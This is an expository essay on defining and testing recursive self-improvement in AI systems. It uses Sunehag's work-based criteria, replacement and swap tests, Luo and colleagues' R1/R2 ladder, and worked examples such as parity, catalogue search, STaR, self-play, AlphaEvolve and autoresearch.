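Scores are an awkward measure when both versions of a system can eventually do the task. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, counts the work needed instead. He defines *work-reducing information* as retained information that lowers the least work needed for the same result. Let r⁺ be a system's state with some component and r⁻ its state without it, and let w be the least work that reaches a required level of performance. The component is work-reducing information if

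w(r⁻) − w(r⁺) > 0

with both values finite. The task, the required performance and the permitted length of the task input must be the same on both sides. The limit on input matters because a hint can do the work of a stored item. A chess program with a table of solved endgames saves a great deal of calculation, but the table saves little if someone tells the program the best move. The formula also leaves out the cost of building the table, which Sunehag treats as a separate task.

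For systems that choose their outputs partly at random, he compares the budgets needed for a given chance of success. In one of his examples, a system succeeds on one attempt in ten from one state and on two in five from another. For a 90% chance of at least one success, it needs 22 attempts from the first state and 5 from the second. A stored note that made that difference for the coding agent would save it 17 attempts.

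Sunehag's simplest case of reuse over a long series of tasks involves parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A machine receives a string that grows by one bit at each stage, and must report its parity each time. If the machine starts over each time, a string of n bits takes n + 1 steps, because it must read every bit and then reach the end of the string.

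Now suppose the machine keeps the previous parity and leaves its reading head where the old string ended, which is where the new bit appears. The machine reads the bit, flips the stored parity if the bit is 1, and reaches the new end. This takes 2 steps, however long the string has become. If the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 arrive one at a time, the correct answers are 1, 1, 0, 1. Rereading the whole string each time takes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 steps, while reuse takes 8.

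Over N stages, starting afresh each time costs

2 + 3 + … + (N + 1) = N(N + 3)/2

steps, against 2N with reuse. For N = 10 this is 65 steps against 20, and for N = 1,000 it is 501,500 against 2,000.

The machine needs both the old parity and its head position. With only the parity, it would have to cross the whole string from the start to find the new bit, and with only the position, it would have to go back and count the ones again. Keeping either one alone saves no steps here, but keeping both saves n − 1 steps at stage n. Sunehag warns more generally that the savings from separate components need not add up, so removing notes one at a time may give a misleading picture of the whole memory's value.

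He calls this pattern *cumulative deepening*. Each achievement is harder than the last when measured from the original starting point, but the products of earlier stages reduce the remaining work. In the parity case, the work needed from scratch and the work saved both rise by one step per stage, so the actual work stays at 2. The next task would take less work only if the saving grew faster than the difficulty.

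This is not recursive self-improvement under Sunehag's definitions. Recursive gain requires a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Even if we count each update of the stored parity as an improvement, the thousandth takes 2 steps, as the second did. The machine always runs the same program and keeps the same two things, and nothing it has stored helps it find a better way to decide what to keep.

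## Taking part in the next round

Sunehag's parity machine uses its earlier results at every stage, but it always updates itself in the same way. In recursive self-improvement, what a system has kept must also affect how it changes next. The changed system has to take part in the next round by doing some of the work of producing the next change.

Readers may not be able to tell from an agent's logs whether this has happened. At step (d), the coding agent replaces its rule for writing notes, and a month later it drafts another version. The first replacement may have shaped the draft, since it left the agent with a record of causes to work from. But the agent might have written much the same draft under the old rule. In both cases, the log would contain a first revision followed by a second.

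### The replacement test

To tell these cases apart, we can run the next round twice, once with the changed system and once with its earlier version doing the same job. If the next change comes out differently, the changed system took part in producing it. Two runs of the same language model also differ by chance, so one run of each version is not enough. The distribution of results has to differ:

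P(next change | changed system does the work) ≠ P(next change | earlier version does the work)

This test uses the same frozen control that establishes reuse, but the later task is making the next change. It does not measure whether that change is an improvement, so an agent that has adopted a bad rule can also pass.

Sunehag's definition of recursive gain includes a similar condition, which he calls self-contribution. A system contributes to its successor if varying some part of the system changes how the successor is made. To test this, the experimenter replaces one component of the system and holds the rest fixed. A part that the successor merely inherits as a copy does not count. For example, if the coding agent passes a copy of a list of office addresses to its successor, altering the list changes what the successor contains but not how it is made.

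The exclusion matters because a system can enter a round both as the worker and as the material. In ordinary neural network training, each step computes a correction to the current weights, so restoring yesterday's weights would change the next correction. If that were enough to count as taking part, every trained network would have taken part in its own improvement. We avoid this by keeping the material the same in both runs and swapping only the worker. A network that learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures has no role as a worker in which an earlier version could replace it, because people supplied the labels and a fixed program computes the corrections.

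*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system in which an outer-loop agent repeatedly revises an inner-loop agent. One run produced an agent called AIDE47. The researchers then compared AIDE47 with the agent that had discovered it by having each act as the outer-loop agent and revise AIDE47 in three runs of 50 steps. They wanted to know which agent was better at revising, but the results were inconclusive. A test of participation alone would compare the revisions that the two agents proposed, regardless of how those revisions scored.

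Records kept from earlier generations make the swap harder to interpret. In *RSI-Env*, a generation ends when a controller accepts a replacement for the live agent. The instructions for each iteration are to inspect the active system, the journal and the earlier experiment records, and to continue from that evidence. A later generation therefore has both a different agent and a longer record, and either could explain why it proposes different changes. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to pair the old agent with the new records, and the new agent with the old ones.

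A negative result can also mislead. Restoring the old version of the first file may change nothing if the coding agent's new rule is also written in a second file. Sunehag makes the same point about components. If deleting one doesn't change the work needed, it may have been useless, or another copy or procedure may have supplied the same result.

### Two readings

Researchers disagree about which part of the system has to change. Under the weaker definition, a loop is recursive once a modified agent does work in the next round. Under the stronger one, the update procedure must change, and later rounds must use the revised version.

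A coding agent that edits its own code shows how the weaker and stronger readings differ. Suppose the agent rewrites its file-search tool, then uses the better tool to propose the next edit to its own code. A fixed program prompts the agent for one edit at a time, runs the same tests each time and keeps whatever scores higher. This loop is recursive on the weaker reading but not on the stronger one.

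*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* gives the strongest support for the weaker reading. In its account, ordinary learning may repeatedly update memory, skills or weights under a fixed rule. It becomes recursive self-improvement when the loop retains a modified agent that takes part in the next cycle, rather than just a solution or a memory item. The procedure for generating and evaluating modifications may stay fixed, though the survey treats changes to that procedure as a deeper form of recursive self-improvement.

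This is reasonable because the fixed part of a loop may contribute very little. "Propose an edit and keep it if the tests improve" leaves nearly everything to whatever writes the edit. The notation of Gong and colleagues makes the dependence explicit. They treat the candidates in a round, D(t), as a draw from a distribution:

D(t) ~ Q(· | S(t), X(t)), where the updater U(t) determines Q

This expression includes both the state S(t) and the experience X(t), so a change to the agent can shift the candidates even if the updater never changes. The survey's "defining question" is whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced, which is close to the replacement test. An agent would not pass just by entering the next cycle with an irrelevant modification.

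Gong and colleagues make the best case for the stronger reading. They reserve the term "recursive development" for changes to the update procedure, because a fault in that procedure can affect many later updates. Investigators must therefore track revised evaluators and updaters as well as the agent's own state.

The weaker reading may also be too broad. The coding agent's time-zone note makes some repairs go more smoothly. The agent then has fewer failed patches to learn from, so it writes a different next note. Someone who applied the replacement test carelessly would count an ordinary note about dates as part of a recursive loop.

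*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also distinguishes recursive self-improvement by whether a system revises its improvement procedure, and illustrates this with variants of a single coding agent. One variant finds that it keeps submitting untested patches and proposes revising its execution prompt. The recursive variant goes further and proposes changing the selection rules in the improvement procedure itself. It tests the candidate procedure by running improvement cycles with it under the same external criteria and total budget. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* similarly points out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without any recursion.

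A single rewrite of the coding agent's rules would meet Gong and colleagues' definition even if the agent never used the new rules. The further condition, that the revision must govern later rounds, comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. This review describes learning with two equations:

x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t); φ(t))

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

Here x is what the robot has learned, D is now its experience, and φ is the update procedure, which selects experience, constructs feedback, and produces and accepts updates. U carries out the update that φ prescribes, and R is whatever revises φ. The recursive connection is the step that puts the new φ from the second equation back into the first.

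The review's example is reward code, a program that scores a robot's attempts during training. Suppose a robot learns to grasp but crushes soft objects. The system rewrites the code so that excessive force lowers the score, keeps the new version, and uses it to train the next policy, the learned controller that turns the robot's observations into movements. The review counts this as recursion within a component, even if the program that writes the reward code never changes. To apply the replacement test, we would train the same starting policy with the old reward code and compare the results.

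If the program that writes the reward code also had to change, then whatever revises that program would have to change too, and so on without end. Sunehag observes that a changing improvement procedure can always be stored as code and run by one fixed interpreter, so some layer can always be described as fixed. The stronger reading is workable only if it asks for a lasting revision to some part of the update procedure. This still excludes, for example, an optimizer that accumulates statistics as it trains, because it executes its procedure without revising it.

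*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sets stricter requirements for what it calls open-ended recursive self-improvement, which has no fixed external standard and can also change the criteria for improvement. Whether the evaluator has to improve is a separate dispute.

### Models that write their own training data

The Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced in *STaR* (2022), starts from questions with known answers but no worked solutions. Prompted with a few worked examples, a language model writes a rationale and an answer for each question. A filter keeps the rationale only if the model's answer matches the known one. For each question it got wrong, the model is given the correct answer and writes a rationale that leads to it. Training then uses both sets of rationales, and the process repeats.

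The training step is the standard one. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the quantity to be minimized, for the rationales that pass the filter, as

L = −E[log π(y, r | x)]

where π(y, r | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y and rationale r, given question x. Minimizing L makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning it has just been right with.

To test whether the newly trained model takes part in the second round, we would start two training runs from the same weights, but have the original model write the rationales for one and the trained model write them for the other. Suppose the original solves 300 of 1,000 questions without seeing the answers and the trained model solves 450. Then at least 150 questions have a rationale that only the trained model could find this way. The two training sets differ, and so would the next models, which means the trained model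 has taken part in the second round.

STaR depends on this contribution, so it can only start if the initial model already does better than chance. GPT-2, an early language model, could not get started even on arithmetic. But STaR uses the same prompts, filter and training step in every round, so it fails the stronger reading. The difference matters on yes-or-no questions, for example, where a model often reaches the right answer by luck and the filter lets through many poor rationales. Even if the model gets better at reasoning, STaR gives it no way to replace the filter.

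Even on the weaker reading, STaR is a borderline case. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* counts this kind of training as self-improvement because the agent's behaviour shapes the data and supervision that determine its future weights. But *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* classes repeated weight updates under a fixed rule as ordinary learning. A model in STaR writes the data from which a fixed recipe computes the change, while an agent that edits its own code writes the change directly.

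The same pattern occurs in robotics. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, RoboCat adapts a policy to a new task, then uses that policy to generate training data for the next general-purpose policy.

Self-play works in a similar way. A program plays games against a copy of itself and learns from the results, and the updated version then plays both sides in the next games. To apply the replacement test, we can keep the current learner but replace its opponent with last month's version. The games would differ, and so would the next update. If the learner now won almost every game, it might learn much less from them.

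Because the opponent improves along with the learner, the games get harder without anyone adjusting them. The rule is still to play the latest version, as it was in the first game, so the system has not revised its own curriculum, though it can look as if it has. For the stronger reading, the system would have to change the rule. For example, it might discover that it had forgotten how to beat an older style of play, start including old opponents, and keep doing so in later training. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* groups self-play with training on a model's own outputs, because in both cases the model's output feeds the loop while researchers still set the objective, the update rule and the tests.

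### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs. Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes altered versions of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best become starting points for the next versions. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. It also achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel (a low-level routine for a calculation that the hardware performs very often) used to train Gemini. The essay presents this speedup as the recursive loop at its simplest, since a model has improved code used in its own training.

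AlphaEvolve's search on its own doesn't fit that description. Gemini makes each new variant by altering a winning program, and the program itself plays no part in the altering. If we put an earlier program back, the next variant would differ only because Gemini started from different code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists AlphaEvolve among the direct precursors of recursive self-improvement because the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating programs remain largely fixed.

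The essay describes a loop that spans Google's development of Gemini as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for loops that include people and several systems, as long as the improvements from one cycle contribute to the capacity for further improvement. More AI participation in the work does not by itself show that such a loop exists.

The replacement test can show how much the kernel contributes if it compares a Gemini trained with the new kernel to one trained with the old kernel. Replacing a newer Gemini with an older one inside AlphaEvolve would probably change the proposals a great deal, but it would not isolate AlphaEvolve's contribution, because people made many of the differences between those models. For the same amount of training, the new and old kernels should produce nearly identical models, because a faster kernel is meant to perform the same calculation in less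 time. If the kernel accounted for a twentieth of the training time, the run would finish about 1% sooner. Google could use the time saved for a little more training, and the resulting model might propose slightly different programs.

So the loop exists if a Gemini trained with the faster kernel proposes further improvements, but this one change has little effect on what that Gemini proposes. The change also meets the stronger reading only weakly. The kernel is part of the procedure that updates Gemini's weights, and AlphaEvolve did revise it, but the revision affects the speed of the updates more than their content. Speed alone can still count to some extent, since one of Schmidhuber's examples of a worthwhile self-rewrite only doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher.

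### An unchanged agent improving another model

In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent proposes a change to the code that trains a small language model. It trains the model for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the model's error on held-out text falls. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports about 700 experiments on nanochat, Karpathy's small-model project, about 20 of which yielded changes that transferred. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by about 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

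If the system is the agent, autoresearch fails both readings. The agent that proposes the seven-hundredth change is the same as the one that proposed the first, and the small models it trains write none of the proposals. The company Prime Intellect later ran the loop for 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline, according to the essay, but more trials do not change the agent either. (A log of failed experiments that the agent consulted could affect its later proposals. In that case the log would be taking part, much like the saved note discussed below.)

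The answer changes if we treat the agent, the training code and the small models as one system. This system has revised the code that trains its models, kept the revision, and used it to train later models. The same happens with the robot's reward code, and by the criterion in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* the system should count as recursive self-improvement, even though the program that writes the revisions never changes. However, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* classifies a similar system, which evolves programs for machine-learning engineering, as a precursor with a fixed outer loop.

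The disagreement is partly about which change is the "next" one. The revised code helps to produce the next trained model, but an unchanged agent writes the next edit to the code, and the earlier edits are only the material it works on. Someone could make the earlier edits contribute to how later ones are written by using the improved code to train the model that runs the agent. Even then, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a change to one component does not necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

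### A saved note about how to improve

Suppose the coding agent adds this line to its memory file: "Before saving a note about a bug, find two other bugs with the same cause." The line is next to the time-zone note and has the same format, but it is advice for writing notes rather than for repairing bugs.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* distinguishes these roles by use, since a robot's predictive model can plan its actions or generate experience for its training. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) applies a similar criterion to agents built on language models. It counts a process as recursively self-improving when accepted changes alter the operation that produces improvements, or the range of options that operation effectively searches, and so change the distribution of future candidates. This includes revisions to meta-skills, which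 are skills for improving other skills. It excludes an agent that only repeats a fixed reflection prompt, because the agent may produce a new lesson after every task without changing how it looks for lessons.

To test the new line, we would give two copies of the agent the same month of logs, one copy with the line in its memory and one without, and ask both for new notes. The logs have to be the same because the time-zone note can affect later notes indirectly, by changing which repairs fail. With identical logs, the time-zone note should make little difference to the new notes, while the line about finding two other bugs should make a large difference. This control would be wrong for STaR, because there the model contributes to the round by producing the experience.

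Although the whole revision is one sentence in a text file, the case passes both readings if the agent follows the line. Otherwise it passes neither. The rule at step (d) was less likely to be ignored if the harness enforced it, since a model can overlook a note in its memory. Xue and colleagues found this with an agent that saved a rule and never consulted it.

| Case | Weaker reading: does the changed system work in the next round? | Stronger reading: does a revised update procedure govern later rounds? |
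|---|---|---|
| Agent that edits its own code in a fixed loop | Yes, if the edits affect its next proposals | Only if an edit changes how it generates, judges or admits later changes |
| Retained reward code | Yes, by scoring the next policy's attempts | Yes, even if the program that writes the code stays fixed |
| STaR | Marginally, as the author of its training data | No |
| Self-play | Marginally, as player and opponent | No |
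| AlphaEvolve's search alone | No, the winning programs are only material | No |
| AlphaEvolve within Gemini's development | Yes, if the new Gemini proposes further improvements, but the kernel contributes little | Barely, since the kernel mainly changes the speed of training |
| Autoresearch, with the agent as the system | No | No |
| Autoresearch, with the training code and small models included | Yes for the next trained model, no for the next edit | Yes, by the same reasoning as for reward code |
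| Saved note about how to improve | Yes, if the agent follows it | Yes, for as long as it shapes later notes |

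## Tests of whether the system has become better at improving

A system can take part in its next change and make that change worse. Suppose the coding agent adopts a rule to save every failed patch in full. Its later notes are very different, so it passes the replacement test. But the notes are long and cluttered, and the agent does a poor job when it next uses them to rewrite its rules. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes the general point that an improver is not necessarily more effective because the system can edit it.

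The agent's score after the change doesn't show whether it has become better at improving itself either, because the score measures how well it repairs bugs. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent cited in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a version's benchmark score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be.

A score taken right after an update also doesn't measure the effect of the next update. *Third Eye* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the gain from the first update, the gain from the second and the difference between them, with an unchanged parent system as the baseline. The baseline is needed because a selective update rule can beat constant updating and still be no better than making no updates. In the paper's experiments, a rule that committed about a fifth of the selected updates scored 0.27 percentage points below making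 no updates, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two formal criteria assess the improver directly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Meng Luo and colleagues) compares the quality of what different improvers produce, while Sunehag compares the work they need.

### From better behaviour to a better improver

Luo and colleagues arrange the possible claims on a ladder, where evidence for a lower claim does not establish a higher one. Let L be a learner, such as a robot's controller, and J(L) its result on a test that the improving system cannot alter. A learning procedure, which is their term for an update procedure, has four parts:

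P = (c, e, d, u)

Here c chooses what experience to collect, e evaluates the outcomes, d selects the training data and u applies the update rule. P(L) is the learner that P produces from L within a fixed budget.

The lowest claim is *behavioural improvement*, J(L′) > J(L), which says only that the later learner L′ does better than L. Next comes the later-learning benefit, where a retained item helps to train a learner while the procedure stays the same. Above that is *procedure improvement*:

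J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

One test is to have the original procedure P and the revised procedure P′ each train a copy of the same starting learner L₀ with the same resources. The procedure has improved if the copy trained by P′ does better. Luo and colleagues call such copies matched learners, because they differ only in the component under test. Suppose a robot's reward code counts a slipping grasp as a success, and someone notices what slipping looks like on camera and corrects the code. If a controller trained with the corrected code grasps better than one trained with the original, the procedure has improved, regardless of who made the correction.

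Procedures can keep getting better while the system that improves them stays the same. Each month, a fixed program could try random variations on the coding agent's rule for writing notes and keep the best one. The rule might improve for a year, but the program would be no better at finding rules in December than in January.

The two highest claims, R1 and R2, are therefore about the improver. An improver I takes a record of failures F and produces a learning procedure I(F). For the robot, I could be an editor that writes reward code. It may retain *repair knowledge* from its earlier edits, such as what distinction motivated an edit, when the edit was valid and whether the learner benefited. Let K₀ be its knowledge before a series of repairs and K₁ its knowledge afterwards. I₀ is the improver with K₀, and I₁ is the same improver with K₁. J(P) is short for J(P(L₀)), the result of a learner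 that procedure P has trained from the common start. The first link of recursion is

R1: J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

On new failures, the improver that has learned from past repairs produces procedures that teach matched learners better than those of its earlier version.

The second link concerns the improver's revision of itself. Let ρ(I, H; K) be the improver that results when I revises itself, using a set of repair histories H and with knowledge K available. Then

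R2: J(ρ(I₁, H; K₁)(F)) > max{ J(I₁(F)), J(ρ(I₁, H; K₀)(F)) }

The left side is the result after I₁ has revised itself using everything it has learned. It must exceed both results on the right. One is the result of I₁ before the revision, so a revision that changes nothing cannot pass. The other is the result after a separate revision of I₁, made from the same histories but without the acquired knowledge. The failures F must be new to both the improver and H.

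The second revision is a *frozen-knowledge control*. It starts from I₁, as the first revision does, and the acquired knowledge is withheld only during the revision. If it started from I₀, it would be behind before any revising began, and we could learn little about the revision itself from the comparison.

A *fixed-improver control* tests whether revising the improver helps. It keeps the initial improver for a whole run while the rest of the system continues to improve. If the run with a changing improver does better, the revisions helped, but the comparison doesn't identify which acquired knowledge was responsible.

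### A worked example of R1 and R2

The numbers in this example are invented. An improver writes rules for turning a coding agent's failures into training data. The data from each rule trains an identical copy of a model, and the score is the percentage of new bugs that the copy repairs.

| Improver that wrote the rule | In symbols | Score, first case | Score, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old improver | I₀ | 50 | 50 |
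| Updated improver | I₁ | 60 | 60 |
| Self-revision with the acquired knowledge | ρ(I₁, H; K₁) | 66 | 66 |
| Self-revision with the knowledge frozen | ρ(I₁, H; K₀) | 63 | 66 |

R1 holds in both cases, since 60 is greater than 50. R2 also holds in the first case, because 66 is greater than both 60 and 63. The self-revision gained six points. Three of them would have come anyway, because new repair histories help even an improver that can't draw on its older lessons. The other three came from the acquired knowledge.

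In the second case R2 fails, because the score of 66 is no higher than the control's. The improver still made itself better, but what it had learned from earlier repairs did not help. Without the control, the two cases would look the same, since in both the scores rise from 50 to 60 to 66.

### The two-round experiment

Luo and colleagues propose an experiment that would test both links on a physical robot. They suggest reward code as one starting point because a baseline already exists. A system called Eureka uses a language model to write such code but does not learn from its past edits.

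The first round tests R1 by giving the old and updated reward editors the same records of new failures, tools, objectives, and revision budget. Each editor writes candidate reward code. Simulation or stored recordings screen out weak candidates before each remaining candidate is used to train a copy of the same controller on a real robot. A check that neither editor can change then scores the controllers.

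In the second round, the updated editor receives more repair histories and revises itself twice, once with its acquired knowledge and once without. Each resulting editor writes reward code to train another copy of the controller. Comparing these two controllers with each other and with the updated editor's controller from the first round tests R2.

If one candidate from each editor passes the screening, each repetition of the experiment requires training four controllers on hardware. Luo and colleagues base their estimate on an earlier robot study, FIERCE, which used 300 practice attempts for each condition. At that rate, four controllers would need about 1,200 attempts, and five repetitions of the experiment would need about 6,000. These totals exclude the final evaluation, resetting the scene between attempts, and repeating the test on other kinds of failure. The experimenters would also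 first have to build up the repair knowledge, and each entry in a repair history needs at least one round of learning judged by physical trials. Luo and colleagues would separately report the resources used to update the improver.

The comparison is informative only if the experimenters freeze the part of the editor that holds what it has learned. If its lessons are in a memory file, code or prompts, they can restore an earlier version of those. An editor that has learned by training is harder to test. Restoring its earlier weights works for R1, but for R2 it would also replace the parent that both revisions are supposed to share. Luo and colleagues say that this control needs its own design.

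The new failures must also come from families the editor has not learned from. Recognizing an old problem and retrieving the old patch is reuse, but it is a weaker achievement than applying a principle to an unfamiliar failure.

When each editor proposes several candidates, the experimenters should choose among them using one set of tests and score the winner on another. *Third Eye* reports that selecting and scoring on the same outcomes inflated the result by about two percentage points when there were three candidates.

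Experimenters must also decide whether the improvers may gather their own experience. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a *common-data test*, which gives both improvers the same experience and so compares only how well they use it. An *interactive test* lets each collect its own within the same limits. The result then also reflects how well each improver finds informative failures, but one may collect better experience by chance. A revised improver may also work well only with the learner it developed alongside, and would then do worse when both improvers start from a different learner.

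### Recursive gain

Sunehag treats improving a system as a task in its own right and asks how much work it takes. A system in state r, the producer, proposes a successor r′. An evaluator scores the pair, so the score measures the successor's gain over its actual producer. An absolute target would be misleading because raising a repair rate to 70% is likely to take less work from 65% than from 50%, even if the system at 65% is no better at improving itself. A fixed outer program records the producer's state, so the improvement process can't inflate its gain by reporting a weaker starting point.

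Let q be a level of gain and λ the maximum length of the task input. Let w(r; q, λ) be the least work with which a system starting from state r can achieve a gain of at least q. A round that leads from r(t) to r(t+1) shows *positive recursive gain* if r(t) helped to produce r(t+1) and

w(r(t+1); q, λ) < w(r(t); q, λ)

with both values finite. The successor then needs less work than its producer for a comparable further improvement. Alternatively, the successor can achieve more with the same resources. Within a common work budget B and the same limit on input, the producer can reach some level of gain q but not a higher level q′, and the successor can reach q′. For systems that sample their changes at random, Sunehag again compares budgets at equal reliability.

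Recursive self-improvement requires more than one such round. Sunehag requires positive recursive gain at every step along a chain of systems, each helping to produce the next. The outer program, the evaluator, the system boundary and the rule for counting work must stay the same throughout. The counting rule can decide the result. For example, a successor that needed half as many hours from researchers but three times as much computation would pass on a count of human work and fail on a count of machine work.

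### Searching a catalogue

In Sunehag's example, a catalogue lists all sixteen four-bit words in an arbitrary order, and a program has to find where a given word is. To find 0000, it divides the sixteen entries by their first bit, then divides the eight that begin with 0 by their second bit, and continues until 0000 is alone. This takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 bit readings. At each division, the program also keeps the group it doesn't need yet.

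The next request is for 1000. The program has already grouped the eight words that begin with 1, so it starts there and reads only 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 bits. The searches for the third and fourth requests also start in a group that the previous search set aside.

| Round | Word requested | Bits read | Instructions | Words now quick to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 30 | 735 | 2 |
| 2 | 1000 | 14 | 598 | 4 |
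| 3 | 1100 | 6 | 525 | 6 |
| 4 | 1110 | 2 | 484 | 8 |

A word is quick to find if the program can locate it within 37 instructions, which is what a search takes when every division it needs already exists. Each round adds two such words, so the gain by this measure is constant. The total number of instructions per round, however, falls by smaller amounts each time, first by 137, then 73, then 41. Every round uses 459 instructions to follow the word through the index, keep records, and write out the producer and successor. Only dividing groups takes fewer instructions, falling from 276 to 139, 66 and 25.

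The first three rounds show positive recursive gain, since each leaves a system that can make the next improvement with less work. When Sunehag undoes the first division made in round one, round two takes 735 instructions again, so the whole reduction in instructions comes from the index that the first search built.

The system retains a better index, but its search program and indexing method don't change, so it would fail the stronger reading of participation, which requires a revised update procedure. Sunehag's criterion allows the change to be in any part of the system, as long as it helps produce the successor and reduces the resources needed for further improvement.

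Reductions of this kind cannot continue forever. If work is measured in whole steps and every successful run takes at least one, each reduction saves at least one step. A system that starts at w₀ steps can therefore make at most w₀ − 1 successive reductions at a fixed level of gain and a fixed limit on input. The catalogue starts at 735 instructions, so at most 734 reductions are possible. Halving the work each time, rounding down, would reach one instruction in nine reductions. To show recursive gain once the work cannot be reduced further, a system has to make larger improvements for the same work, or the experimenters have to change the gain level or the input limit.

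### Quality of result and work required

R1 and R2 compare the results achieved with fixed resources, while the first form of recursive gain compares the resources needed to reach a fixed result. The two kinds of test can favour different improvers. One improver might quickly find a rule that trains models to a score of 60 and then stop making progress, while another takes much longer to reach 60 but eventually reaches 66. The first wins if the budget is small or the target is 60, and the second wins if the budget is large or the target is 65. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore separates three measures: final performance at a fixed budget, the area under the learning curve, and the resources needed to reach a set threshold.

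The catalogue passes Sunehag's test but can fail a comparison of results like the one in R1. With a budget of 800 instructions, the system can complete another round both before and after round one, and it adds two quick words either way, so a test that requires a better result would show no improvement. With a budget of 600, the system can complete the round only after round one, when it needs 598 instructions instead of 735, so a comparison of results would show the difference.

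The invented scores of 50, 60 and 66 can give the opposite outcome. In the first case they pass R1 and R2. Suppose the old improver raised the score from 50 to 60 by its own work in 100 trials, and the updated improver raised it from 60 to 66 in another 100. Suppose also that neither could have gained more from those trials, and that the updated improver needs more trials than the old one for any given gain. If the evaluator counts points gained over the producer, there is no recursive gain, because the successor is worse at making the next improvement than its producer was.

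The criteria give different results here because they make different comparisons. R2 compares two revisions of the same parent, so it shows whether the acquired knowledge helped. Recursive gain compares a successor's next step with the equivalent step by its producer, which had a different starting point, so it shows whether improvement has become easier overall.

A lower cost can also mislead without a control. Luo and colleagues point out that costs may fall because a robot laboratory reuses its equipment or because the later tasks are easier. They treat falling cost as evidence for R2 only after the controlled comparison has established the link. Sunehag's check on the catalogue, which undoes one division and measures the work again, serves a similar purpose.

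### Are the tests too strict?

Hardly any published work meets these standards. Chen and colleagues read 114 studies in full, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison. Only four ran an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with the same budget. So few research programmes supply this evidence that the standards may require something real programmes cannot do.

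The four studies show that the comparison is possible. Chen and colleagues call it a *swap test*. The earlier and later improvers each work on the same starting system with the same budget, and an independent test scores the successors. *SelfSearch* ran one version of its system with a fixed improver and another without access to past records, which come close to the two controls that Luo and colleagues describe. Such controls are less informative when they compare only whole runs. By the tenth round, the changing improver and the fixed one are working on different systems, so a difference in results may come from the improver or from the system it is improving. The swap test avoids this problem because both improvers start with the same system.

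A clear answer is hard to get because a difference of three points, like the one between 66 and 63, is small compared with ordinary variation. If each model is tested on its own set of 100 bugs, the standard error of the difference is about seven points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take roughly 2,000 bugs per model, even ignoring variation between training runs. Testing both models on the same bugs would usually reduce this error, but repeated runs would still be necessary. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* compared AIDE47 with the agent that discovered it, and the result was inconclusive after three runs each. Chen and colleagues read 90 studies of recursive self-improvement and found that only 22% tested two or more repetitions of the full loop.

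For a large language model, training four matched copies to test one revision could cost more than the revision is worth. A company could run the comparison on small models, but the result might not hold for large ones. When the improver's knowledge is in its weights, as it often is after training, there is no settled control for R2 yet, so such a system might satisfy R2 without anyone being able to show it.

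This is a good reason to keep "not shown" separate from "absent", but not to accept weaker evidence for the same claim. Luo and colleagues use three grades of support: a system has machinery that could change its improver, it produces a result consistent with R1 or R2 but without the necessary control, or it passes a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues also match the evidence to the claim. Demanding tests such as the swap test apply to teams that say their system has become better at improving, not to those that claim only a better coding agent.

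The swap test can also help decide which agent should produce further revisions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* proposes that a revised agent should take over this job only if it does it better than its predecessor. A programme that skips the comparison risks giving the job to an agent that is better at fixing bugs but worse at improving agents.

### When later improvements are harder

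A system can get better at improving while the remaining improvements get harder, because the easy ones usually come first. If the two effects cancel out, each round takes as much work as the last, and the system looks as if it has learned nothing about improving.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates these effects in a mathematical model of AI research. In the model, recursive gain is the effect of better AI on later research productivity. Frontier hardness is how much the productivity of further improvement falls as capability advances, with the recursive contribution held fixed. A steady pace could therefore come from a large recursive gain offset by problems quickly getting harder, or from little of either.

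The catalogue can show the same effect if the requests come in a different order. Suppose that after 0000 the program looks for 0010, then 0100, then 1000. By the same counting rule, the four rounds take 735, 484, 525 and 598 instructions, and each still adds two quick words. The work rises after the second round, so by Sunehag's criterion there is no further recursive gain. But without the index every round would take 735 instructions, so the earlier searches still save 251 instructions in the second round, 210 in the third and 137 in the fourth.

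Sunehag calls this case repeated savings and distinguishes it from recursive gain. In repeated savings, the products of earlier work let each new advance take less work than it would have without them. Such savings can continue even as successive advances require more work, and he cites economic research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell in many industries. On his definitions, a system that only keeps pace with harder problems has repeated savings but no recursive gain.

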